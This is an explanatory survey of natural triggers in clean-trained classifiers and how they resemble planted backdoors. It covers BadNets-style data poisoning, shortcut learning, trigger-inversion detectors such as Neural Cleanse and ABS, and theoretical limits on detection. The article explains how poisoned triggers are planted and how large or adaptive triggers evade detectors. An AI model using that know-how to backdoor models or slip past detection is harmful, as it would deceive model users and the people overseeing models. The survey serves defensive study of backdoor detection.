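# Natural triggers in clean-trained AI models and how they mimic planted backdoors

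## What backdoors, triggers and learned shortcuts are

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden weakness tied to a pattern called a trigger. The model gives a particular wrong output when the trigger appears in an input and works normally when it is absent. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a word in a film review or a colour filter over a whole photograph, as long as the same change works on many different inputs. Most research on backdoors concerns planted triggers, whose effect somebody deliberately put into the model. But clean-trained models, which are trained by a standard procedure on data that no adversary altered, can also respond to triggers. A small pattern that reliably pushes a clean-trained model towards one wrong answer is called a natural trigger.

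### How an attacker plants a trigger

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The model computes these probabilities using many adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, developers collect labelled images and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. They then test the model's accuracy on labelled images not used in training. Nobody specifies what a stop sign looks like, so the model learns whatever patterns in the pixels correlate with the label.

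Data poisoning exploits this by altering or adding training examples to change how the trained model behaves. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *BadNets*. They picked training images at random, added copies carrying a small mark, gave the copies a label they chose, and trained the network on the mixture. For handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the bottom right corner was enough. When they labelled marked copies of one digit as another, the network gave that wrong label on more than 99.9% of marked images, while its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

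Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on photographs of US traffic signs, using a sticker about the size of a Post-it note and relabelling the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The poisoned networks classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on whether the sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned network. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A buyer who tests such a network on ordinary images sees nothing wrong, because none of the images carries the sticker.

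In this attack the stop sign is the victim class, the class the input really belongs to, and the speed-limit sign is the target class, the one the trigger makes the model output. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying the trigger for which the model gives the target output. A label-specific trigger works on inputs from one victim class, whereas a universal trigger works on inputs from every class. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence agency IARPA's TrojAI research programme on backdoor detection, describes how the programme's testers planted label-specific triggers. They put the patch on victim-class images with a false label, and also on images of other classes with correct labels. The model then had to learn the combination of patch and class, because the patch alone no longer predicted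 the false label.

In the *BadNets* experiments, Gu and colleagues also showed stickered signs to the unpoisoned network, and its average accuracy fell from 90% to 82%. The stickers therefore did some harm by themselves, but far less than they did to a network poisoned to give random wrong labels, which got only 1.3% of stickered signs right. This comparison ties the failure to the poisoning, but someone who receives a finished model from a stranger usually has no clean version to compare it with.

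### Shortcuts, and other ways a clean model acquires a trigger

Poisoning works because training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label. Ordinary data contain many such features that nobody planted. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. Such a rule relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

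Reese and colleagues give an example from intelligence work. Suppose an analyst trains a classifier to identify the type of facility in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field beside them and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate soccer fields strongly with schoolyards. It then misclassifies a military base with a soccer field as a schoolyard. An adversary who learned of this error could build soccer fields on military bases to hide them from the classifier. The soccer field would then act as a trigger, like the sticker on the stop sign, even though nobody tampered with the training data.

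Reese and colleagues' classifier is hypothetical, but the mechanism behind it is well documented. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on those from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there. The usual accuracy test does not catch this shortcut, because developers typically split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, and the token predicts pneumonia equally well in both. Only images in which the token does not predict pneumonia expose the shortcut.

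Not every natural trigger is a shortcut in this sense. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) took a clean classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made it classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. A bird classifier should use beaks to identify birds, but this one gives the junco's beak so much weight that a small patch resembling it can override the rest of the picture. Liu and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are inevitable because any two classes must differ in some features, and those features can serve as a trigger. This is clearest for classes that look alike. It is less obvious why a small patch should turn every class into one target. For pairs that look nothing alike, they suspect the dataset, which may contain some feature of the target class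 far too often. Tao, Shen and colleagues give a simple example of how that could happen in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*. If one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the glasses may become a trigger for that person's name.

### A definition that leaves out the origin

If stickers and soccer fields do the same work, one definition might cover both. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, proposed one. They write f for the model, L for the loss, and g for the trigger, which they treat as a function that takes an input x and returns the changed input g(x). For a patch, g overwrites a few pixels and leaves the rest alone. A model has a backdoor vulnerability if somebody can find a g such that four properties hold:

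- Functionality: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs. Its average loss L(f(x), y) against the true labels y stays below a small threshold.
- Exploitability: the model assigns the changed input to the target class y_t.
- Uniformity: the same g does this for most inputs of the victim class. The formal version merges this with exploitability in one condition, that the average of L(f(g(x)), y_t) over victim-class inputs stays below a small threshold.
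- Stability of human perception: people would classify g(x) as they classify x. A "human function" stands in for their judgement, and its answers before and after the change must agree, again up to a small threshold.

The last condition allows conspicuous triggers, such as a yellow note on a stop sign, because drivers still recognize the stop sign. But it excludes some cases that other researchers would accept. Liu and colleagues remark that if a picture from another class covers 80% of an image, the model will very likely name that other class, and they are willing to call the covering piece a natural trigger. A person would probably name the other class too, so under the four-property definition the model has not made an error.

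Nobody can compute the human function, so in practice Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on the size of the change. They measure size differently for different triggers, using the number of altered pixels for a patch and statistics of image style for a colour filter. This makes the definition usable but somewhat arbitrary, because whether a model has a backdoor vulnerability now depends on where the researcher sets the limit and how high an ASR counts as success.

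None of the four properties refers to an attacker, the training data or anything else about the model's past. Tao and colleagues intended this, and compare backdoors to vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which count as vulnerabilities whether they were planted or introduced by mistake. They treat origin separately. A planted backdoor requires malicious tampering with the data or the training procedure, while a natural one occurs in a model whose data and training were sound. Demonstrating all four properties therefore does not establish a backdoor's origin.

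### Adversarial examples and universal perturbations

Researchers knew that clean models are easy to fool long before anyone spoke of natural backdoors. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker computes the alteration for that one input and must compute another for the next, whereas the same trigger works across many inputs. Few dispute this distinction in principle, but it can be hard to draw in a test. Reese and colleagues note that when a patch causes strong misclassification, the cause could be a planted backdoor or an adversarial weakness, because both make the model behave in very similar ways.

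Universal adversarial perturbations are harder to categorize. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that adding a single, nearly invisible pattern to almost any natural image makes a state-of-the-art classifier misclassify the image with high probability. Such a pattern seems much like a natural trigger, and researchers disagree about how much the two differ.

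Tao and colleagues describe universal perturbations as narrower in scope than triggers. In their account, a universal perturbation changes each pixel by no more than a small amount and aims at no particular wrong class, whereas a trigger has a target and may be a patch, a filter or a distortion. These restrictions matter in practice. When Tao, Shen and colleagues adapted a universal-perturbation method to look for a trigger that turns sea turtles into kangaroos on a clean ImageNet model, the trigger it found altered about 50,000 pixels and had an ASR of 2%. Their own method found a trigger of 822 pixels with an ASR of 70%. Later work has relaxed the restrictions. *CD-UAP* (2020) introduced universal perturbations that let the attacker choose which classes to attack, which comes close to a label-specific trigger.

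*Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that process program code, separates universal perturbations from natural triggers much more sharply, by their causes. It treats a universal perturbation as an artificial product of optimisation that need not correspond to anything meaningful. A natural trigger comes from a real feature of the training data, such as a variable name that happened to go with one label, which the model learned as a shortcut. This distinction is awkward because Chen and colleagues also find their natural triggers by optimisation. They reply that the search only reveals what the model had already learned. That may well be right, but checking this for a particular trigger also requires looking for the feature in the training data.

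Wang and Zhao (2025) argue in *BackWeak* that a true backdoor trigger should work only on a model that somebody has tampered with, so a benign model should rarely give the target output on triggered inputs. On this view, a pattern that already works on a benign model is an adversarial perturbation, and "natural backdoor" is close to a contradiction. By the same standard, they call it debatable whether several published attacks are backdoor attacks at all, because the triggers resemble universal perturbations and might have fooled the model without any poisoning.

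In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) use the resemblance between natural and planted triggers to examine suspect models. They compute universal perturbations on these models and report that backdoored models need smaller perturbations than clean models do, so the difference is one of degree.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but some of the proposed criteria are harder to apply than others. Anyone with the finished model can measure a pattern's size and its ASR. Tracing the pattern to a feature of the training data requires access to that data, and Wang and Zhao's test requires a comparable model known to be clean, but someone who suspects an attack often has neither.

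### Natural backdoor, natural trojan or natural vulnerability

The terminology reflects some of the same disagreement. Liu and colleagues used the terms "natural backdoors" and "natural triggers" in 2021, and Tao and colleagues adopted the first. When their study appeared at a conference in 2024 as *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues), they used "inherent backdoors" instead. Chen and colleagues defend "natural backdoor", arguing that it highlights the similarity to software vulnerabilities, which also tend to arise unintentionally.

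In the TrojAI programme, the usual word for a backdoor is "trojan". The testers who studied clean models chose "natural vulnerability" over "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model, and a brittle or spurious feature is not evidence of such intent. The final report's executive summary and the title of the testers' own chapter still use "Natural Trojans". "Natural vulnerability" is also somewhat broader than the four-property definition. It covers any change to a feature that alters the model's answer while the true class stays the same, even if the wrong answers do not share a single target.

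The choice of word affects how people act. Liu and colleagues hold that nobody should blame a model's creators for natural backdoors and that users can keep using such a model with discretion, but that a model with a planted backdoor is malicious and should not be used. Tao and colleagues stress that an attacker can exploit either kind equally well. Both points can be true, because how dangerous a trigger is and who is responsible for it are separate matters.

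Backdoors, triggers and learned shortcuts all become relevant when someone inspects a model of unknown history. Suppose a company downloads a traffic-sign classifier, and a detector that searches by optimisation finds a small patch that makes the model classify nine in ten stop signs as speed-limit signs. The company has good reason to fix or discard the model. But if the model was clean-trained, the detector has produced a false positive, and accusing the supplier of sabotage would be unjust. The company therefore also needs to know what finding a trigger implies about whether an attacker planted it.

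## How detectors reconstruct a trigger from a trained model

Trigger inversion requires only a trained model and a small set of correctly labelled pictures. A company that downloads a traffic-sign classifier can usually use it, even without the training data or any idea what a trigger might look like. The detector picks one class as the possible target and uses optimisation to search for a pattern that makes the model assign pictures from all other classes to that class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version, and most later detectors of this kind build on it.

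### The search in Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse represents a trigger by two grids of numbers. The pattern δ holds a colour for every pixel of the picture. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern shows there. Stamping the trigger on a picture x produces

x' = (1 − m)x + m·δ

at each pixel separately. Where m is 0, the original picture stays as it was, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. With m at 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 stamped with black drops to 180. A real sticker has only zeros and ones in its mask, but the optimiser needs the values in between so that it can improve the mask in small steps.

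For a suspected target class t, the detector looks for the m and δ that minimise

L(f(x'), t) + λ|m|

over the available clean pictures, with f and L again the model and the loss. The first term is small when the model assigns the stamped pictures to t. The second term penalises large triggers, because |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so that a solid square of four by four pixels counts as 16. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, and Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the pictures end up in t. The procedure resembles training, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the optimiser changes the trigger.

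This search nearly always succeeds, because a mask that covers the whole picture with an image of class t works even if nothing smaller does. Finding a trigger is therefore very little evidence of a backdoor, so the detector repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the masks.

The reconstructed trigger can look different from the planted one. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted a white square of size 16 in a digit classifier, and the search returned a patch of size 12 in the same corner. The penalty on trigger size removes redundant pixels, and the model may never have learned the exact shape. The mismatch was much larger in two face-recognition models that other researchers had backdoored by targeting particular internal units. The planted masks had sizes of 3,481 and 3,598, and the reconstructed ones 311 and 574. The reconstructed triggers also appeared in other places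 and looked different, but they still worked on more than 97.5% of pictures.

### The outlier test and a worked example

Neural Cleanse decides whether a mask is suspiciously small using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Suppose a model has ten classes and the search returns masks of sizes 30, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 97.5. The smallest mask is 67.5 away from it, and the other nine are between 2.5 and 17.5 away. The median absolute deviation is the median of these ten distances, which is 10.

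Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, assuming the sizes follow a normal distribution. The result is 14.8, so the class at 30 scores 67.5 / 14.8, or about 4.6. Wang, Yao and colleagues call this score the anomaly index, and treat a class as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. None of the other nine classes scores above 1.2, so the detector reports a backdoor with one target class. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the same class would have scored only about 2.7, because the outlier itself inflates the spread.

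Now suppose that nobody tampered with this model. Its ten classes are badges. Nine differ in their large coloured shapes, and the tenth has a small red star that appears on no other badge. The model has learned to associate the star with the tenth badge, so it classifies any other badge stamped with the star as the tenth. The search finds a mask of size 30 for the tenth class and the same sizes as before for the others, so the index is again 4.6. The verdict is also the same, because the calculation uses only the ten mask sizes.

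The threshold of 2 is also less exact than it looks. Wang, Yao and colleagues say that a class above it has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, but this applies to one class at a time. If mask sizes were independent draws from a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary classes would have masks small enough to be flagged by chance, and roughly one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class. Real mask sizes evidently don't follow this pattern, since in the published tests every clean model stayed below 2, including one with 1,283 classes, while all six backdoored models scored above 3.

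Those results are good, but they come from only a few models. In the backdoored models, the test also flagged classes that nobody had attacked, 23 in one face-recognition model and one in another. Wang, Yao and colleagues did not consider this a practical problem, because the extra classes were more vulnerable than the rest, so the warning is useful to the user, and because retraining the model to ignore the reconstructed triggers reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is a fair answer if the user wants to repair the model, but it doesn't help them find out whether the supplier is honest.

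### Starting from the neurons: ABS

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) start with the model's neurons, the small units arranged in layers that compute its answer. Each neuron passes on a number called its activation. They reasoned that poisoning teaches the network to treat the trigger as a strong feature of the target class, and that at least one neuron comes to represent it. Setting that neuron to the right activation should then make the network misclassify a picture as the target class even without the trigger. ABS stands for artificial brain stimulation, by analogy with passing a current through brain tissue to see what happens.

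ABS needs one clean picture per class. It runs each picture through the network, then varies the activation of one neuron while holding the others in its layer at their observed values, and records the output for each class. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal picture, and the output for "car" rises sharply when the activation is near 70. ABS ranks neurons by how much more they raise the output for one class than for any other. For each class, it uses the smallest increase across the pictures, because a planted trigger should work on any picture.

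The ranking yields guesses about the target class. ABS tests them by optimising a patch for each of the top ten neurons. The patch must increase the chosen neuron's activation, change the other activations in its layer as little as possible and stay within a size limit. Liu, Lee and colleagues expected this to be hard in a clean model because the same part of a picture influences many neurons, so one cannot be changed alone. Finally, ABS stamps the patch on pictures held back from the search and measures the ASR.

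ABS avoids a full search for every class because the neurons narrow down the targets. On one network that classifies 43 traffic signs, it took 560 seconds, compared with 30,200 for Neural Cleanse. ABS bases its evidence on how often a patch below the size limit works, whereas Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes between classes.

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. For nearly all the backdoored models, the reconstructed patch worked on at least 90% of pictures. Most clean models scored far lower, but a few trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached 80%. Some of these models' patches looked like antlers and caused other pictures to be classified as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the models had learned to associate antlers with deer from ordinary photographs.

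The researchers also ran the ABS detector on 30 models from a public collection, whose history they did not know. It found a patch that made one age classifier place 88% of test faces in the 25-to-32 bracket. The next-highest figure among the 15 age classifiers was 57%. They called the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", and the evidence supported little more than that.

### What later inversion methods changed

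Tao, Shen and colleagues later improved the optimiser, tracing a weakness of Neural Cleanse to the product m·δ. The search has to tune two quantities that depend on each other, and it often settles on a mask with hundreds of faint values that it cannot set to zero without losing the effect. Their method drops the mask and optimises the change to each pixel directly, with a penalty designed to leave most pixels unchanged. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse's trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels to make the model classify planes as dogs, with an ASR of 66%. The new method's trigger changed 39 pixels and had an ASR of 83%.

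So clean models seemed hard to attack partly because the search was weak. But a better search also shrinks the reconstructions of planted triggers, and detection depends on the difference in size between triggers reconstructed from clean and backdoored models. In tests by Tao, Shen and colleagues, that difference grew for some attacks. Neural Cleanse missed all four models backdoored with WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole picture, giving them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74. With the new search, the indices ranged from 2.25 to 3.15. The gain was modest for polygon-shaped patches, where the new search raised the accuracy of K-Arm, an already strong detector, by 2 percentage points.

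Other work widens the range of triggers that detectors can reconstruct. A colour filter, for example, changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so no fixed patch describes it. ABS already included a simple search for such filters. In *UNICORN*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier methods fail to generalise because each assumes a particular way of constructing the trigger. Their method therefore optimises the space in which the trigger is defined as well as the trigger itself. *BEAGLE* (2023) gives examples of inversion methods that work against one attack but fail against another.

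Researchers have also extended inversion to other kinds of model. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) applies it to encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers and have no classes. The triggers it reconstructs from clean encoders scatter over almost the whole image, while those from backdoored encoders use far fewer pixels and cluster towards the corner where the planted square was. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies inversion to CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. It caps the change to each pixel at 4 steps out of 255 and compares ASRs, which should be high for backdoored classes and near zero for the others.

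*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) made a more basic change. A clean class may reach an extreme score simply because it is easy to tell from all the others, so the method uses a few clean examples to estimate the class's own features and suppresses them during the search. This should leave little for the search to find in a clean class, while a target class keeps the contribution of its planted trigger. The method would probably suppress the red star, which is one of its badge's own features. It might also suppress a planted trigger that resembles the target class. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the approach to language models, where the search is over words.

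### The assumption that small triggers are planted

Wang, Yao and colleagues state the reasoning behind Neural Cleanse as a chain of inequalities. Write d_t for the size of the smallest change that sends every input to class t, and |T| for the size of a trigger that somebody planted for t. Then, for every other class i,

d_t ≤ |T| ≪ d_i.

The left inequality is true by construction, because if the planted trigger works on every input, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger. The right inequality assumes that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice and that unattacked classes need much larger changes. A detector also relies on the converse of the inequalities, since it infers a planted trigger from a small mask, when they only predict that a planted trigger will produce a small mask.

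Even with size limits and better optimisers, the detectors all assume that a small, reliable trigger can exist only if someone planted it. Suppressing a class's own features first weakens this assumption, but detectors still treat any small trigger that remains as planted. The assumption holds often enough to be useful. Reese and colleagues report that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the TrojAI rounds. But the assumption can fail in two ways.

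One is a small natural trigger, such as the antlers or the red star. Liu, Shen and colleagues describe a real case similar to the badge example. A clean model from the second TrojAI round classified synthetic traffic signs, and two of its classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS searched for a patch that would turn one sign into the other and found one with pixels resembling that symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

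Cases like this become more likely when a detector looks for label-specific triggers. Each trigger only has to make the model mistake one class for another, and the difference between the two may be tiny. The detector must also search every ordered pair of classes. A model with 43 classes has 1,806 such pairs, and in many of them the two classes may look alike.

The assumption also fails when the planted trigger is large. In the ten-class example, a planted trigger whose reconstructed mask had size 70 would score about 1.9 and pass as clean. Wang, Yao and colleagues produced this failure by enlarging a white square planted in a model for German traffic signs. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, in pictures of 32 by 32, its mask was similar in size to those of the other classes. The limit varies with the task because the test compares each class's mask with the others. Wang, Yao and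 colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the picture in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, but only up to 18% in a digit classifier with ten. Liu, Lee and colleagues found a much lower limit on CIFAR-10, where Neural Cleanse detected every trigger covering up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those covering 6% and none of the larger ones.

Attackers have little reason to keep their triggers below such limits. Liu, Lee and colleagues point out that nobody sees the trigger until the attack begins, and by then its size may not matter much. The planted polygons in the second TrojAI round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. In a composite attack, the trigger is the presence of two particular people in one photograph, so it is as large as the photograph's subject.

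A detector can allow for larger triggers by raising its size limit, but then it finds natural triggers in many more clean models. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that ABS's false alarms on the TrojAI models rose steeply as they raised the limit. Lowering the limit reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more planted triggers. If some natural triggers are smaller than some planted ones, no size limit can separate the two groups, which is why researchers have tried adding tests after the inversion.

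### When the search stops at the wrong trigger

Even a small planted trigger can escape detection, because the search may find another pattern first. Liu, Lee and colleagues planted a yellow rectangle in a CIFAR-10 model, with "airplane" as the target class, and ran Neural Cleanse repeatedly from different random starting points. About 60% of runs returned something close to the rectangle, and the other 40% returned a pattern that probably represented a wing. Both patterns satisfy the first term of the objective because they make the model predict "airplane". But the wing pattern may be no smaller than the patterns for other classes, in which case the outlier test won't flag the airplane class.

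*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) connects this failure to universal adversarial perturbations. An optimiser improves a trigger by small steps and stops at a local minimum, where no small step helps, even if a much better trigger exists elsewhere. Universal perturbations minimise the same loss as Neural Cleanse, and ordinary models are vulnerable to many of them, so there are many local minima where the optimiser can stop. The paper shows cases on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which Neural Cleanse found highly successful triggers for classes that nobody had backdoored. One of the CIFAR-10 triggers looked like an airplane.

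Reconstructing the wrong trigger also hampers backdoor removal, which is commonly done by retraining the model on pictures that carry the reconstructed trigger and the correct label. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that this often failed, even when the reconstructed mask was small, because the pattern differed too much from the planted one. In larger models, Neural Cleanse could often correctly flag a model without recovering the exact trigger the attacker had used.

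Their remedy is to compare the suspect model with a repaired copy. They make the copy using a small set of trusted pictures, changing the model's internal representations but keeping its weights close to the original. Then they search for a trigger that makes the original model answer t while the repaired model still gives the correct label. A planted trigger should fool only the original model, whereas a wing or a universal perturbation should fool both and so score badly in the search. The anomaly score measures how much more often the trigger succeeds on the original model than on the repaired one, so a score near zero means that the repair made little difference.

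Lukas and Kerschbaum measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their method did better than Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images they tried. It reached 0.97 for a simple patch planted with 4,000 images in an ImageNet model, but only 0.76 for a patch planted with 50 images in a CIFAR-10 model, although that trigger worked every time. Its lowest ImageNet score was 0.55, for an attack whose planted trigger was itself an adversarial perturbation.

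## Theoretical arguments that a trigger does not reveal its origin

Every detector described above assumes something about planted triggers, usually that they are small. Researchers can look for better assumptions, but several theoretical results show that a detector always needs one. To see why, suppose that many of the cats in a photo collection wear hats. Their owners may have liked hats, or an attacker may have added these photographs so that a hat would make a model answer "cat". If both histories lead to the same photographs with the same labels, they also lead to the same models, and no examination of the data or the model can tell which history occurred.

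### A trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) develop this argument for image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an idea from robust statistics, which studies how to draw reliable conclusions from partly corrupted data. But the guarantees in that field rely on knowing how the good data are distributed, for example that they roughly follow a normal distribution, and nobody has such a description of photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from features already in the data.

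They give two demonstrations. For the first, they generated images of hats and pasted them onto varying numbers of cat pictures in ImageNet, leaving the labels unchanged because the pictures still showed cats. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained models towards "cat". The pasted hats looked only somewhat realistic, but better editing could make the pictures look untouched. Somebody inspecting the dataset would then find no wrong labels and nothing to show that an attacker had chosen the hats.

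The second demonstration uses ordinary ImageNet, with no tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier answer "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues say that most definitions would count this as a backdoor. That is debatable, because a person looking at a dog with a tennis ball might accept "tennis ball" as one correct answer. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a clearer example from Liu, Lee and colleagues, who found that antlers can trigger the answer "deer" in CIFAR-10 models. Adding antlers to a picture of a plane does not make "deer" a correct answer. These cases show that planted and natural triggers can look alike, but not how often they do.

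### Four assumptions and how they fail

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, but an attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples that blend in with the clean ones. Others, including Neural Cleanse, make assumptions about the trigger itself, such as its size or shape. The hats evade these defences because a hat can be large without looking suspicious.

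A third group assumes that learning the poisoned examples does not help the model with clean ones. This works well against many attacks but can fail when the attacker alters pictures and keeps their correct labels.

The remaining defences assume that the features a model needs appear in more clean training examples than an attacker can alter. A developer can then train separate models on different parts of the data and combine their answers, so that a few poisoned examples cannot change the result. But many useful features in real datasets appear in only a few examples, so the method can guarantee protection against only a small number of poisoned examples while keeping its accuracy competitive.

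### The strongest feature in the data

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one tied to the attack's success: the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature as a yes-or-no function of the input, such as whether a picture contains cat ears. A feature's support is the set of training examples for which the answer is yes, so a planted trigger's support includes all the poisoned examples.

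To define strength, they consider models trained on random subsets of the data. The output function g(k) is the average output, on examples with the feature, of models whose training subset contained exactly k examples with the feature but not the example being tested. The output here is a margin, the model's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other class. For a poisoned example with a false label, that label is the attacker's target class. The strength of the feature is

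s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the gain from one more training example with the feature. If the average margin is −2 with ten such examples and −1.5 with eleven, then s(10) is 0.5. One more picture of a rare dog breed improves a model's recognition of that breed considerably, whereas one more picture containing grass changes very little.

Khaddaj and colleagues planted a trigger by putting a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and relabeling those pictures as a single class. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned pictures varied from model to model. For each picture tested, they averaged the margin over the models that had trained on exactly k poisoned pictures and not on that picture. The margin on poisoned pictures rose steadily with k, while the margin on clean pictures did not depend on k.

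The formal assumption compares the trigger only with features whose support is the same size, p. It requires the trigger to be stronger than all of them, by some fixed amount, at k = αp, where α is the share of the data in each random subset. Khaddaj and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that an effective attack must raise g from a low value at k = 0 to a high value at k = p, so s must be large somewhere in between. This is correct, but s need not be large at αp.

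One of their eight test attacks shows the gap. It poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and cut accuracy on pictures with the trigger to 13%. Yet when each subset held half of the data, the trigger's strength was essentially zero, presumably because the models had already learned it and further examples had no effect. The estimated strength at each training example separated poisoned from clean examples poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.61. The area was 0.99 when each subset held 30% of the data, and in the other seven attacks it was at least 0.97 even with half of the data.

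The detector built on this assumption can be used without knowing the trigger. It searches for groups of training examples that most increase the model's margins on one another, and gives high scores to examples that often appear in such groups. It then removes the highest-scoring examples, and the developer retrains the model. In the first test attack, this raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 20% to 85%. But the detector requires the training data, so a company that has only downloaded a finished model cannot use it.

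### When a natural feature is stronger

Every dataset has a strongest feature, even if nobody tampered with the data. On clean CIFAR-10, the search would still return some group of examples, perhaps the deer with antlers, and the detector would remove them. The output function does not distinguish natural features from planted triggers either. The support of the tennis-ball feature consists of unaltered photographs of tennis balls, and a model trained without them would presumably not respond to the ball, just as a model trained without the poisoned pictures does not respond to the red square.

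Khaddaj and colleagues reply that if some other feature is stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a more effective trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. As with the extra classes that Neural Cleanse flagged, this reasoning makes sense for repairing a model but not for judging its supplier.

Chen and colleagues face a similar problem with models that look for security flaws in code. The function strcpy copies text without checking that it fits in the space available, so its presence is a legitimate warning sign. They therefore define the risk as a model's abnormal reliance on a feature, and being highly predictive is not enough to make a feature a natural backdoor. They admit that the boundary is not always clear, because one feature can carry both real information and an accidental correlation. Abnormal reliance is also a matter of degree, and either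 an attacker or a lopsided dataset can produce it.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) turns the general argument into a theorem. In its setup, a fair coin flip determines whether an attacker tampers with the training data. Without tampering, all N training examples come from a clean distribution P₀. With tampering, each example has probability γ of coming from a different distribution P_b instead. A standard procedure then trains a model on these examples. The detector receives the model and some additional clean examples, and must determine whether the attacker tampered with the data.

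Guessing gives the wrong answer half the time. Pichler and colleagues consider a universal detector, one whose error rate stays below some limit α for every permitted pair of P₀ and P_b. They permit only pairs that are far apart, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β for a small β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event, so it is 1 when they never produce the same example.

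In an easier version of the task, the detector is given the training data and an exact description of P₀. Even then, if the set of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing for some combination of clean data and attack. The result also applies to a company that has only the finished model, because it has less information.

If the set of possible examples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum for N that grows roughly with the square root of the set's size. For images, that size is the number of possible combinations of pixel values. With β at 0.001 and an error rate of 10%, a universal detector for images like those in CIFAR-10 would need at least 10^3697 training examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten.

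Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the set of possible examples is small enough and the data are plentiful. Even with only 100 possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned and β again at 0.001, their formula requires about 3.8 million training examples to guarantee an error rate below 10%.

The numbers for images are enormous because the theorem allows any clean distribution over all combinations of pixels, nearly all of which look like noise. Real photographs have much more structure, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific scenarios. The theorem also lets the attacker adapt to the detector. In their toy example, the detector measures every data point along one direction and checks whether the measurements have the expected distribution. The attacker knows the direction, so they flip labels and shift points without changing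 those measurements. Even at a poisoning rate of one half, the test on 150 examples gave a p-value of 0.24, which is not statistically significant. A test along another direction might well have exposed the attack.

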